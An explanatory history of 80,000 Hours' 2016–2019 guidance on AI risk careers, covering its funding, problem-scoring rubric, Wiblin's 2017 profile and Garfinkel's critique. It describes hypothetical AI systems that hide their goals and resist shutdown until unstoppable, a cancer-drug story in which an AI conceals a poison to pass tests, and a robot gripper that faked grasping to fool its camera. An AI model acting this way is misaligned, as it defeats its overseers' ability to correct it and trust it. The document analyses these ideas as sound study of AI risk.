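# 80,000 Hours' guidance on AI risk and careers, 2016 to 2019

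## What is 80,000 Hours, and how did it decide what to recommend?

80,000 Hours is a non-profit organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life (forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years). It publishes its research free on its website. Between 2016 and 2019 it also ran workshops, advised people one to one and, from 2017, produced a podcast. It then placed the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the world's most pressing problems, and urged readers with suitable abilities to work on them as technical researchers or in policy.

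### Origins and money

Todd was studying physics and philosophy at Oxford when he heard the philosopher Toby Ord argue that some charities do vastly more good than others. About a week later he signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members promise a tenth of their income to effective charities. He and MacAskill then wondered whether the same reasoning applied to choosing a career, and in early 2011 they gave a lecture on it to just over twenty people. The organisation grew out of that lecture. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), an interview recorded in November 2019, Todd recalls that about six of the listeners later made large changes to their careers. The project was first called High Impact Careers, then briefly 70,000 Hours. Students ran it unpaid for a year, until BBC coverage and a couple of hundred thousand in donations let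 them hire staff. The interview's introduction dates the founding to 2012, the first year with paid staff.

All this happened inside what became effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and reasoning how to help others most, and then to act on the answer. In 2011 the Oxford group set up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as a legal umbrella for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. The tie was practical as well as intellectual. According to 80,000 Hours (2016), in its annual review for that year, CEA did most of its operations work and held its accounts, and the provisional budget for 2017 included a £34,300 contribution to CEA. (The umbrella body took the name Effective Ventures in 2022, and 80,000 Hours has since left it for two legal entities of its own.)

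80,000 Hours was still small in 2016, when it had about four full-time staff and spent about £250,000. Its site had about 834,000 visitors between January and November that year. Its target audience was talented graduates in their twenties, mostly from leading universities. It measured its success in "plan changes", meaning changes to people's career plans that it credited to its own work.

80,000 Hours' funding then grew quickly, mostly from one source. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its first grant to 80,000 Hours, of $1,125,000. For 2018 it had proposed to give the smallest of three sums: $1.25 million, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or the amount that would bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. The second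 was the smallest, so the renewal was $510,000. In February 2019, Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019) recorded a much larger grant of $4,795,803 over two years, or about $2.4 million a year, several times what 80,000 Hours spent in 2016.

When Open Philanthropy made the first of these grants, it thought 80,000 Hours' track record was good overall, but it found some of the organisation's documents "salesy" and judged that they overstated its impact. It also thought that many of the biggest successes had come from personal networking, which would be hard to scale up.

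The people who paid for 80,000 Hours' guidance, the people it cited and the people who wrote it moved in one fairly small circle, though this doesn't make the advice wrong. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) disclosed his trusteeship that August in connection with a separate grant to CEA. The smaller donors in 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours also interviewed him for its 2017 article on that risk.

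### Problem, role, person

80,000 Hours gave most of its advice in two kinds of article. In a *problem profile*, it assessed how pressing a global problem was and explained how a person could work on it. In a *career review*, it assessed a single career path's impact, its entry routes and the sort of person it suited. The two covered successive steps in choosing a career. In 2019 Todd described starting with the most pressing problems, then identifying the bottlenecks that hold each one back and the roles that might relieve them, and finally asking which of those roles a particular person would do well.

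That last step is the test of *personal fit*. Todd advised starting with something easy, such as talking to someone in the job, and leaving trial work or a long visit until later. He mentioned an academic who had agonised over spending a sabbatical year in another place without thinking of going there for a week. From a shortlist, he favoured the option that would do the most good if it went well, provided there was a clear backup plan. He also complained that readers relied too heavily on the organisation's rankings, which he regarded as prompts for ideas, not a list of the best careers for everyone. Wiblin and colleagues published this account at the end of the period, after readers had misread the advice for several years, so it is tidier than what a reader in 2016 would have had.

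With AI, the two articles appeared in the reverse order. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) summarises a career review from December 2015, and the first problem profile on AI followed in April 2016. In the earlier piece, 80,000 Hours expressly declined to judge whether AI risk deserved people's careers. It deferred to others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the blog Wait But Why, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It was presumably relying on GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which was labelled a shallow overview, researched and vetted to a lower standard than GiveWell's usual recommendations, and which Open Philanthropy later published under the same title. So for about four months, 80,000 Hours was explaining how to enter the field without having published its own judgement of the problem. It said it did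 this because many of the people it coached already wanted to do this research.

### The vocabulary

To compare problems, 80,000 Hours used three factors.

- *Scale* is how large the problem is: how many people it affects, and how badly. For AI the measure was the chance of a serious catastrophe within a century.
- *Neglectedness* is how little work the problem already gets. Early workers on a neglected problem can pick off the easiest useful discoveries, while the ten-thousandth researcher in a crowded field usually adds less. Annual spending served as the gauge.
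- *Solvability* is how far extra effort would help. For AI, 80,000 Hours asked how much of the risk would disappear if the total effort doubled.

A problem needs some of each factor to be worth working on. Working on an enormous threat is a poor use of a career if nobody can influence it, and so is working on an easy problem that thousands of people are about to solve anyway. In 2016, 80,000 Hours worked with a research group called the Global Priorities Project to turn the factors into numerical scores and apply them to its problem profiles.

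*Career capital* means the skills, credentials and connections that help a person have more impact later. For someone who hopes to do safety research, a doctorate in machine learning is career capital. Unconventional work can also build it. Todd recalled a person who had a realistic chance of getting a television show in India as a magician. He thought this might well build more career capital than a consulting job, since it would teach the person about the media and win an audience in an important country.

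A field is *talent-constrained* when a shortage of suitable people holds it back more than a shortage of money does. In its 2015 review, 80,000 Hours reported that some AI risk groups, especially those with strong academic ties, found it harder to identify researchers they wanted to hire than to raise funds. It added that this was recent and could reverse. Whether a field is talent-constrained matters for career advice because a capable person can usually do more for such a field by joining it than by donating.

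*Earning to give* means taking a well-paid job, such as trading, in order to donate much of the income. The press associated 80,000 Hours with this idea in its early years, although the organisation later turned away from it. Todd himself turned down an offer from an investment firm. His reason, which he called the multiplier argument, was that helping even one person a year into a high-impact career would do more good than any single career of his own.

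Later in the period, 80,000 Hours also used the term *priority paths* for the types of role it most wanted filled in its top problem areas.

### What a reader in 2016 needed to know about AI

In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional at Go, a board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Around New Year 2017 an improved version won sixty online games in a row against leading professionals. Some experts had not expected a program to play Go this well for another decade.

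The technique behind it was *deep learning*. The program contains a large network of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the output improves, so a programmer does not write out the rules for good play. AlphaGo's networks learned first from records of human games and then by playing against copies of themselves, and a search procedure used their output to choose which lines of play to examine. Another DeepMind program learned to play Atari video games from the score alone. In his 2017 profile, which survives in a repost on American Security Today, the organisation's director of research, Robert Wiblin, credited the advance to better algorithms, faster processors, bigger data sets and heavy investment by companies such as Google. He acknowledged that these were only games. A system that plays superb Go can do nothing else, but AlphaGo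 showed that progress could outrun expert forecasts by years. It did not show how far away *human-level AI* was, meaning AI that can do most or all human mental work about as well as people can.

The argument that such a machine would be dangerous came chiefly from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). By *superintelligence* Bostrom meant an intellect far beyond human abilities in nearly every field. He argued that once machines reached roughly human level they might improve quickly, perhaps by doing AI research themselves, and that the first project to pull ahead could end up with decisive power over the world. He also argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, however pointless to us. Most goals would give a system reason to keep running, protect its goals from change and gather resources, because these are useful steps towards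 achieving them. A machine told to make paperclips would therefore have reason to resist being switched off and to use the matter people are made of for something else, even if it had no hatred of them. It might also behave well while it was weak, because obedience would serve its goal until it could no longer be stopped.

Bostrom drew from this the *control problem*, also called value alignment, which is how to make a highly capable machine do what people want without harmful unintended results. *Technical safety research* is work on this problem in mathematics, computer science and machine learning. *AI policy and strategy* is the study and practice of how governments, companies and society should make decisions about AI. Bostrom's case was conditional and rested on philosophical reasoning about possible machines, with little evidence from existing ones. A reader could accept every step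 and still think the danger was a century away.

### The documents, and what is left of them

80,000 Hours announced its first AI problem profile in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* in April 2016, the month after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

| Date | Document | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Career review of AI risk research | Known from its summary |
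| April 2016 | First problem profile on AI risk | Known from its announcement |
| May 2016 | Online career guide | Gave way to the key ideas page in 2019 |
| August 2016 | AI safety syllabus | No later update on record |
| December 2016 | Annual review | Online, with later notes added |
| First half of 2017 | Second problem profile on AI risk | Known from copies |
| By June 2017 | Guide to AI policy careers, by Miles Brundage | Companion interview online |
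| June 2017 | Career review of machine learning PhDs | No later update on record |
| March 2018 | Interview with Jan Leike, a safety researcher | Online, with an independent copy |
| August 2018 | List of the most pressing world problems | Revised since |
| November 2018 | Guide for machine learning engineers, by Catherine Olsson | No later update on record |
| January 2019 | Guide to working in US AI policy | Revised July 2023 |
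| November 2019 | Key ideas page | Kept under revision |

Several of these dates come from two topic archives on the 80,000 Hours site, one on AI in general and one on safety research. An entry with no update listed is the best available sign that the text has not changed since it was first published, though small corrections can go unlabelled.

Interviews are steadier evidence than articles because they record what somebody said at a known time. 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* dates from 6 June 2017, and in its introduction 80,000 Hours described Brundage's guide as recently launched. An archived copy of 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* also exists. Todd's interview is similarly useful for the key ideas page, which he and his colleagues planned to keep rewriting. Wiblin told listeners to follow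 the page if the two ever disagreed, but the recording is the safer guide to the advice as it stood in November 2019.

The 2017 problem profile needs the most care as a source. A bibliographic catalogue lists it as Wiblin (2017), *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, but the catalogue's abstract does not match the summary in the repost, which suggests that the text under that title changed at some point. In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published a new and longer profile, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, whose arguments and estimates date from that year. The repost includes figures for 2017 and the organisation's scores at the time, so it is better evidence of what readers saw in 2017.

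## Why did the 2016 and 2017 problem profiles call AI risk a top problem?

80,000 Hours published its first problem profile on AI risk in April 2016 and called the risk a top problem, a judgement it had withheld four months earlier. It wrote in its announcement that many experts saw a significant chance of machines with superhuman abilities within the century. Such machines could do great good, but they could also cause a catastrophe through accidents or misuse. Work on the danger seemed mostly neglected, with funding well under $10 million a year. The main way to help was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics on keeping an AI's actions and goals in line with human intentions, even if it was much more intelligent than the people it served.

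The announcement did not explain why a machine would go wrong. The fullest explanation from the period is in Wiblin's 2017 profile, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, as reposted by American Security Today. He put the problem in 80,000 Hours' first tier, "among the most pressing problems to work on". He also labelled the profile "medium-depth", which meant that the organisation had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise and looked closely at one or more of its main uncertainties, but probably still had gaps in its understanding. He wrote that he and his colleagues were sceptical when they first encountered these ideas in 2009, but became more worried the more they read.

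He interviewed Bostrom, Tallinn, Leike and Brundage, among others. They included Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that was one of the first groups to worry about the problem, and Daniel Dewey, who worked full-time on finding researchers and funding opportunities in the field. Everyone he named already worked on AI risk or paid for others to do so. Such people can explain the argument well, but they are not the most likely to find its flaws. Sceptics appear in the profile only through their published writing.

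### The argument, premise by premise

Wiblin wrote for general readers and did not number his steps. Taken apart, his argument has six premises.

1. Machines may come to surpass people at most or all mental work during this century.
2. Power follows intelligence, so humanity's fate could come to depend on those machines.
3. It is hard to give a machine a goal that captures what people really want.
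4. A capable machine with the wrong goal would conceal it and resist correction.
5. Very few people are working on the problem.
6. Useful work on it is possible now.

Wiblin based his claim that machines may surpass people on expert opinion and on AlphaGo. He cited surveys of computer scientists, and the worries of Stephen Hawking and of Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. He was struck not only by AlphaGo's victories but also by its discovery that moves people had dismissed as foolish for thousands of years were better. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, concluded that humans had been completely wrong about the game. Wiblin admitted that technological forecasts have a poor record, but he claimed only a significant chance that machines would surpass people, which is all his argument needs.

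The profile used a comparison with gorillas to link intelligence to power. The fate of gorillas now depends on what people do, which Wiblin attributed almost entirely to human intelligence. If machines became more intelligent than people, people could end up in the gorillas' position. But humans gained this power as a species, over many generations, by working together and passing on what they learned. One clever person alone in a forest doesn't have the same power over the gorillas there. The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that machines as a group could come to dominate humanity, but much less to the profile's later, bolder claim that a single superintelligent machine with one poor instruction could pose a large risk.

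On the difficulty of setting goals, Wiblin quoted Russell's warning that misaligned goals and capable decision-making could together cause "species-ending problems". Wiblin added that almost any goal researchers have proposed for a superintelligent machine would have harmful side effects. He compared such a machine to a heat-seeking missile, which follows anything hot, and wrote that the machine would do exactly and literally what people first programmed it to do. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of deep learning, in which programs teach themselves from feedback. People still choose the feedback, and may choose badly, but the program's behaviour then develops through training rather than from a literal reading of a command.

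To readers who wondered why people couldn't simply switch the machine off, Wiblin gave the same answer as Bostrom, that it would behave well until nobody could stop it. It might even know that its makers intended something else, without this changing what it did. Wiblin presented all this as something that would "of course" happen, and gave no example from a real system.

Wiblin's evidence that few people worked on the problem was more straightforward. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide did, while companies and governments spent over a hundred times as much on making AI more powerful as anyone spent on making it safe. He was less sure how much these people could achieve. He said that researchers had solved few of the technical questions, though they understood much better than a few years earlier how intelligent systems could go wrong. So little had been written on policy that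 a single paper could be a large contribution. His example of a useful career was Paul Christiano, a gifted mathematics student who did research in learning theory, wrote about AI safety on his own, and then took a job at OpenAI, a laboratory founded in 2015. Even if no worthwhile research were possible yet, people could build a community that would be ready later. These points do not show that extra researchers would make AI safe, and Wiblin acknowledged this by listing the unknown difficulty of the problem among the reasons for doubt. He still thought that humanity could probably solve it with enough effort.

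The profile also described dangers that do not depend on a machine having the wrong goal. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about Open Philanthropy's work, Dewey (2017) separated *misalignment risks*, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from *strategic risks*, which concern how powerful governments and companies will react to advanced AI. Wiblin's six premises are about misalignment. He also mentioned strategic risks: an arms race between countries, robots in war, mass unemployment, and the question of who should choose the goals of a machine that would remake society. He warned that mistakes in handling these could end in disaster even if researchers solved the control problem, but he gave them much less space than misalignment and no worked example.

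### The cancer drug

The example he did work through was about misalignment. The owners of a drug company use machine learning to invent and test new compounds. As the algorithms improve, keeping people involved becomes impractical, and people's ideas are usually worse anyway, so the owners let the system design and run more of the experiments. Eventually they give it the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. It offers a compound that does very well in early tests, and after several years people everywhere are taking the drug. Then a molecular clock inside the compound releases a poison that kills everyone who has a trace of it in their body. The system had found that the surest way to bring cancer rates to zero was to kill people before they were old enough to develop the disease. It had also predicted this would work only if nearly everyone took the drug, so it combined the poison with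 something helpful.

Wiblin called the story highly simplified and said the concern was not about this case in particular. Its logic still shows that goals that sound the same can differ, since a world without people would have "fewer cases of cancer" but no "people living free of cancer". The story also shows how deception can arise without malice, since the drug contains the helpful ingredient so that people will buy it. It also shows why good test results may prove little, since the drug is designed to pass every early test.

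As a forecast, the story depends on several assumptions. The owners have given the system enough autonomy to design and run its own experiments, and no chemist, regulator or rival company analyzes the compound in the years its use is spreading. The system has one fixed goal, given to it as a phrase, which it pursues literally. Yet it understands people well enough to predict what would persuade billions of them to take a drug, so it can hardly have misunderstood what its owners meant. Wiblin would reply that it understands and doesn't care, but that leaves open how training could have produced such a system. The story also has no smaller failures beforehand, such as an earlier version alarming its owners by proposing a cruder poison, and nobody has another AI system that could examine the compound. A reader who doubts any of this can still believe that badly chosen goals are dangerous, but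 will find it harder to believe that people would have no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

### The objections in the profile, and the fire insurance reply

Apart from the view that such machines were a long way off, Wiblin reported three objections from people he named. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected machines to become better than people at every task and eventually to supersede them. But he thought this would happen so gradually, and involve so many actors, that none of them would become particularly influential. He described this future in his book *The Age of Em*. Wiblin presented Hanson as thinking that AI would never get the opportunity to cause destruction on a global scale. That makes Hanson sound more reassuring than he was, because a world where machines have superseded people may not be good for people. His view does count against the story of one machine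 and one bad instruction, since a machine with many near-equals cannot easily take over.

Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that designers could build AIs as passive tools instead of active agents. A tool gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent acts on its own answer. The cancer story suggests that this would help only to a degree. People in the story choose to take the drug the system gives them, but their choice protects nobody because they can't see what the compound will do. A mere tool, though, would have no aim of its own in the world and so no reason to hide a poison. By 2017 Karnofsky had changed his view significantly and represented one of the field's major funders. Wiblin reported this without the reasons. A critic's change of mind is some evidence, but without the reasons a reader can't tell what was wrong with the original idea.

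Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, disputed many of the predictions in *Superintelligence* and doubted that anyone could say much of value about the distant future. But if nobody can foresee what advanced AI will be like, nobody can be confident that it will be safe, or that research done in 2017 would apply to it.

Wiblin gave a general reply instead of answering the three men one by one. He said he was relieved that experts disagreed, that he and his colleagues were not the best qualified to judge, and that after looking into the substance they mostly sided with the more worried camp. Since a significant and growing share of experts were concerned, he thought it prudent to work on the problem in case they were right, and he compared this to buying fire insurance without being certain that a house will burn down.

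The insurance comparison is a good reply to anyone who would wait for a consensus before acting, but a weaker argument for making AI a top priority. Insurers can price fire insurance because they have records of how often houses burn down. There was no such record for AI, and Wiblin's estimate of a 1 to 10% chance of serious catastrophe within a century was a matter of judgement. An insurer also pays out after a fire, whereas safety research might fail to prevent the harm. The research would take a tiny share of humanity's resources, but it could take up a reader's whole career, and those years could not also go to pandemics or nuclear weapons, where the same reasoning applies. The comparison shows that a modest probability can justify some effort, but not how much, or how AI compares with the alternatives.

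### Garfinkel's critique of the classic arguments

A much more detailed criticism came from within the same circle, and 80,000 Hours published it on its own podcast. Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, had become interested in AI by reading *Superintelligence*. His interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), came out on 9 July 2020. Garfinkel then opened a discussion thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he mentioned that he had recorded the interview about a year earlier, so his criticisms date from around the middle of 2019.

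Garfinkel criticized the case made by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had developed similar arguments since the 2000s. Wiblin's profile followed that case closely and recommended Bostrom's book as the key work, so most of the criticisms apply to the profile too. Garfinkel agreed with Bostrom that, in principle, a system could pursue almost any goal with great skill, and he did not share the common complaint that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to do something stupid. His three objections concerned the step in the classic arguments from what is possible to what is likely.

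Garfinkel first questioned the assumption of a sudden jump. In what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, AI has only modest effects on the world until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly the abilities of a human mind. Bostrom and others had written at length about what might follow as that system improved itself, but Garfinkel complained that they had written very little about why AI would reach that point so abruptly. He could recall nothing in *Superintelligence* that addressed the question directly. He thought it more natural to expect AI systems to take over more tasks each year, so that by the time one of them could do everything a person can, the world would already be full of other very capable systems. Another possibility, which he took from his colleague Eric Drexler, was that specialised systems would keep outperforming general ones, and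 that very general systems would never matter much.

If AI develops gradually, people can see trends and prepare, though Garfinkel conceded that they may prepare badly, as with climate change. They can also use existing AI systems to check new ones. Most importantly, they are likely to see small failures before large ones. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues about a robotic gripper, trained in simulation, that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it wasn't. Its designers caught this crude kind of deception. He put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, but called the number somewhat made up.

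Some researchers, especially at MIRI, did expect a jump. One reason they gave was that relatively few generations separate apes with rudimentary tools from a species that has gone to the moon, so machine intelligence might also cross a threshold quickly. Garfinkel said he would take this more seriously if somebody worked out the analogy in detail, but he had never seen more than about a page on it. Some people objected that he was discounting arguments merely because nobody had written them up. They had a point, since an unpublished argument can be sound, but it is still awkward for a field to ask people to change careers based on reasoning they cannot read.

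He next objected to the idea that engineers first make a machine intelligent and then, before some deadline, have to work out which goal to give it. In machine learning, a machine's intelligence and its goals usually develop together. If somebody trains a cleaning robot in simulation and rewards it only for removing dust, it will throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would put such a robot on the market, so its makers need better ways of conveying what they want before they have a useful product. Progress on goals is then part of progress on ability, and there is less of a race between the two.

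Garfinkel acknowledged limits to this argument. It is easy to notice a robot wrecking the furniture, but much harder to tell whether an AI city planner has slightly the wrong aims. Methods might become good enough to produce plausible plans but not the right ones, a gap he called an "unhappy valley". Wiblin's cancer drug is an example, because its early results look excellent and the harm comes years later. Garfinkel also accepted that someone who wanted to cause destruction might build a system that no sensible developer would.

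The last objection concerned *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's claim that the same steps are useful for very different goals. Writers often inferred from this that an advanced AI would probably seek power at people's expense. Garfinkel replied that the number of possible designs with some feature is little evidence of what engineers will build. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but aeroplanes fly with them all shut. The process that produces the machine matters more, and if progress is gradual, developers can keep steering away from harmful designs. For the same reason, he distrusted stories about an AI taking commands literally, such as the cancer drug example. People who trained a system to follow requests would presumably reward it for understanding them in the ordinary way.

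The counterargument Garfinkel took most seriously was *mesa-optimisation*, the idea, recently described by MIRI researchers, that training might leave a system with goals of its own that happen to produce good behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. The system might also conceal those goals, as in Wiblin's fourth premise. Garfinkel admitted that he did not fully understand the argument. He again answered that if progress is gradual, clumsy attempts at deception, like the lies children often tell and adults often catch, will come before competent ones.

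Much therefore depends on the first objection. Garfinkel himself said that his reassurances grew weaker as the pace of change increased. Someone who expects a sudden jump can accept his remarks about cleaning robots and aeroplane windows and still be as worried as before.

He still thought the danger could be real. He compared himself to a reader who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof, so that the theorem may still be true but the proof hasn't shown it. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold since he first read *Superintelligence*. His remaining concern about accidents rested on a simpler argument, that AI systems already misbehave in small ways and that the consequences could grow as the systems become more powerful and people use them more widely. Some of his concern was about other things, such as war and political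 instability.

He still thought AI was one of the best areas to work in. As 80,000 Hours (2020) summarised his view, no way of improving the long-term future is certain to work, so an area with plausible ways to help and very few people working in it is much better than most others. To show how neglected the area was, he estimated in an afterthought to the interview that the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more to make and market than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research.

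He differed from the profile on what to tell individuals. He was happy to encourage a machine learning researcher who cared about the long-term future to work on safety, but was uncomfortable urging a biologist who was leaning towards preventing pandemics to switch. He worried that effective altruists sometimes gave the impression that everyone should switch. He also wanted much more effort to go into finding out whether the arguments were right. That seems a better conclusion from the fire insurance comparison than the profile's, since people with little idea of how likely a fire is should spend some of their money on finding out.

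Some people thought Garfinkel's criticism of the classic AI risk arguments went too far. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* answered the 158-minute interview with 80 minutes of video recorded for an AI safety reading group. It also fairly pointed out that an interview is harder to analyse critically than a formal article. Garfinkel had the same complaint about the arguments he was criticising, many of which existed only in conversation or private documents.

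### What remained of the case in 2026

80,000 Hours has rewritten its case more than once since then, in Hilton's 2022 profile and again in February 2026. In the later article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) makes a five-step argument. First, AI could replace human workers in the most economically valuable fields. Second, that could transform society as deeply as farming or industry did. Third, the change could be extremely fast, especially if AI systems take over improving AI. Fourth, such a change would bring several grave dangers at once, some of which could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Fifth, people can do something about these dangers, but far too few are trying.

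The 2026 argument repeats parts of the 2017 one. Wiblin had also opened with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and had also argued that the problem was neglected and that progress was possible, although the estimated number of people working on it has since risen from under a hundred to a few thousand. 80,000 Hours still uses the insurance reasoning too, and thinks that even a 10% chance of rapid transformation is reason enough to prepare. Its claim is now stronger, because it ranks the challenges from advanced AI as the most pressing problem rather than one of the most pressing, as it did in 2017.

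Qureshi's 2026 article drops the examples of the cancer drug, the missile and the machine that obeys its instructions to the letter, and it no longer relies on a single system. Wiblin had argued that power would come from superior intelligence, but Qureshi argues that it would come from labour. Companies could run thousands or even hundreds of millions of copies of an AI worker, and whoever controlled them, or the systems themselves, could then do without human cooperation. Garfinkel had given at least a one in three chance to something similar, a long-run acceleration once human labour no longer limits research and growth, so this version fits his picture of many capable systems better than the old one did. His question about speed still applies, since Qureshi concedes that shortages of computing power, energy or data might slow the feedback and that some tasks might still need people.

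The strategic dangers that Wiblin treated briefly are now central. Small groups could use AI to seize power, terrorists could use it to make biological weapons, and great powers could go to war over it. Qureshi also asks whether AI systems might themselves have interests that matter, a question absent from the 2017 text. The menu of problem profiles on the 80,000 Hours website now has separate entries for power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration, catastrophic misuse, the moral status of digital minds, and "gradual disempowerment". The 2017 text presented Hanson's expectation that machines would gradually supersede people as a reason to worry less.

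80,000 Hours still accepts Wiblin's premise that a capable system would deceive its overseers, and now thinks evidence supports it. According to the 2026 article, theoretical worries such as deceptive behaviour are increasingly coming true in practice. Garfinkel had expected such signs to appear well before any catastrophe, and developers to stop and fix the fault when they saw them. The article gives less reason to expect developers to stop, since it describes AI companies as under pressure to develop the technology quickly without fully accounting for the risks.

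## How did AI risk get its score, and does the arithmetic hold?

Wiblin's 2017 profile gave AI risk 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, for a total of 27. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains what these scores mean. An 80,000 Hours index lists Wiblin as the framework's author and says it was written in April 2016 and last updated in October 2019. The current copy contains small later edits, but its tables fit the notes Wiblin put beside the 2017 scores.

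| Factor | AI's score | Wiblin's note | What the rubric gives that score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 of 16 | 1 to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years | Between a 1% (14 points) and a 10% (16 points) cut in the risk of extinction |
| Neglectedness | 8 of 12 | $10m of annual funding | $10m a year, or 100 full-time staff |
| Solvability | 4 of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1% | Doubling the effort solves 1% of the problem |

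### What a point is worth

80,000 Hours used a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference, because problems differ so much. The world spent about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, a gap of more than a thousandfold that a linear scale of 1 to 16 could not show.

The logarithms also explain why 80,000 Hours added the scores. It wanted to know how much good an extra person or dollar would do, and it split that quantity into three parts that multiply together:

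good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the problem) × (share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort that one extra dollar buys)

The last part is neglectedness. A dollar is a bigger percentage increase in a field with $10 million of spending than in one with $10 billion. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so the three scores can be added. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours (2017) announced that it had redefined solvability in this way. It had previously scored solvability by a qualitative description, which did not fit the multiplication.

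AI's scores follow from the notes. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of 1 to 10% is about 3%, which gives 15 points. However, Wiblin estimated the chance of a "serious catastrophe", while the rubric's column is about extinction or an equivalent loss in the value of the future. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be serious, but most survivors' descendants would still have a future. The score is right only if nearly all the catastrophes Wiblin had in mind were as bad as extinction.

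The rubric also includes a table that converts total scores into impact. At 28 points, one extra person cuts existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. AI's score of 27 corresponds to about a third of that, or a roughly 1 in 300,000 chance that one extra person prevents the end of civilisation. With 7.5 billion people alive, this is equivalent to saving more than 20,000 lives. 80,000 Hours called such absolute figures extremely approximate and advised readers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

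### Other problems on the same scale

The organisation's 2016 ranking of ten areas put AI risk first and health in developing countries last. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the scores made AI more than a thousand times as promising, which means the two scores differed by more than six points.

Most of the gap between climate change's score and AI's came from neglectedness. In April 2016, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 2 out of 12 on this measure, the score for a problem that attracts about $10 billion a year, while AI's score of 8 corresponded to about $10 million. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, disputed the climate scores in *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019) and proposed a total of 24. That total would have moved climate change up to "recommended" and put it three points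 behind AI's 2017 total. Under 80,000 Hours' own rule, a gap of three points or less was a close call, and a gap of four or more gave reasonable confidence that the higher-scoring problem was the better one to work on.

Smoking in developing countries shows how hard it was for an ordinary health problem to score as high as AI. 80,000 Hours' *Smoking in the developing world* now describes the problem in words instead of scores, but the rubric can be applied to its figures. Smoking causes the loss of around 100 million years of healthy life annually, which is worth 12 points for scale. Spending of $100 million to $1 billion a year is worth 4 to 6 points for neglectedness. Even if smoking got the full 8 points available for a problem that doubling the spending would end, its total would be 24 to 26, still below AI's. 80,000 Hours thinks smoking is quite intractable, so the total would be lower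 than that.

An older list had much smaller gaps. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) scored causes from 1 to 5 relative to one another. Global catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI, got 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for being uncrowded, which add up to 11. Global health got 2, 5 and 3, which add up to 10. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to read too much into the order, which depended heavily on its assumptions. The move to a logarithmic rubric was reasonable, since causes can differ a thousandfold, but it meant that a judgement about relative importance carried far more weight.

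### Where the money and staff figures came from

Wiblin wrote that the world had spent $3 million on AI safety in 2015 and would spend $9 million in 2017, although the note beside the score rounds the 2017 figure to $10 million. His figures match those in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a February 2017 guest post on the site of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The post put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. For 2017, its table forecast about $9.1 million and its chart $10.5 million. The chart's figure was higher partly because it included a guess for an organisation that the table left blank.

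The author added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, counting only part of the budget if an organisation also did other work. For companies, the author asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety and multiplied the answer by a rough $300,000 per researcher a year. The author called the 2017 forecast "a very loose guess". The total left out mainstream computer science that might help, such as work on verifying that software does what it should. It could also rise without any increase in research, because a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI might cost ten times as much.

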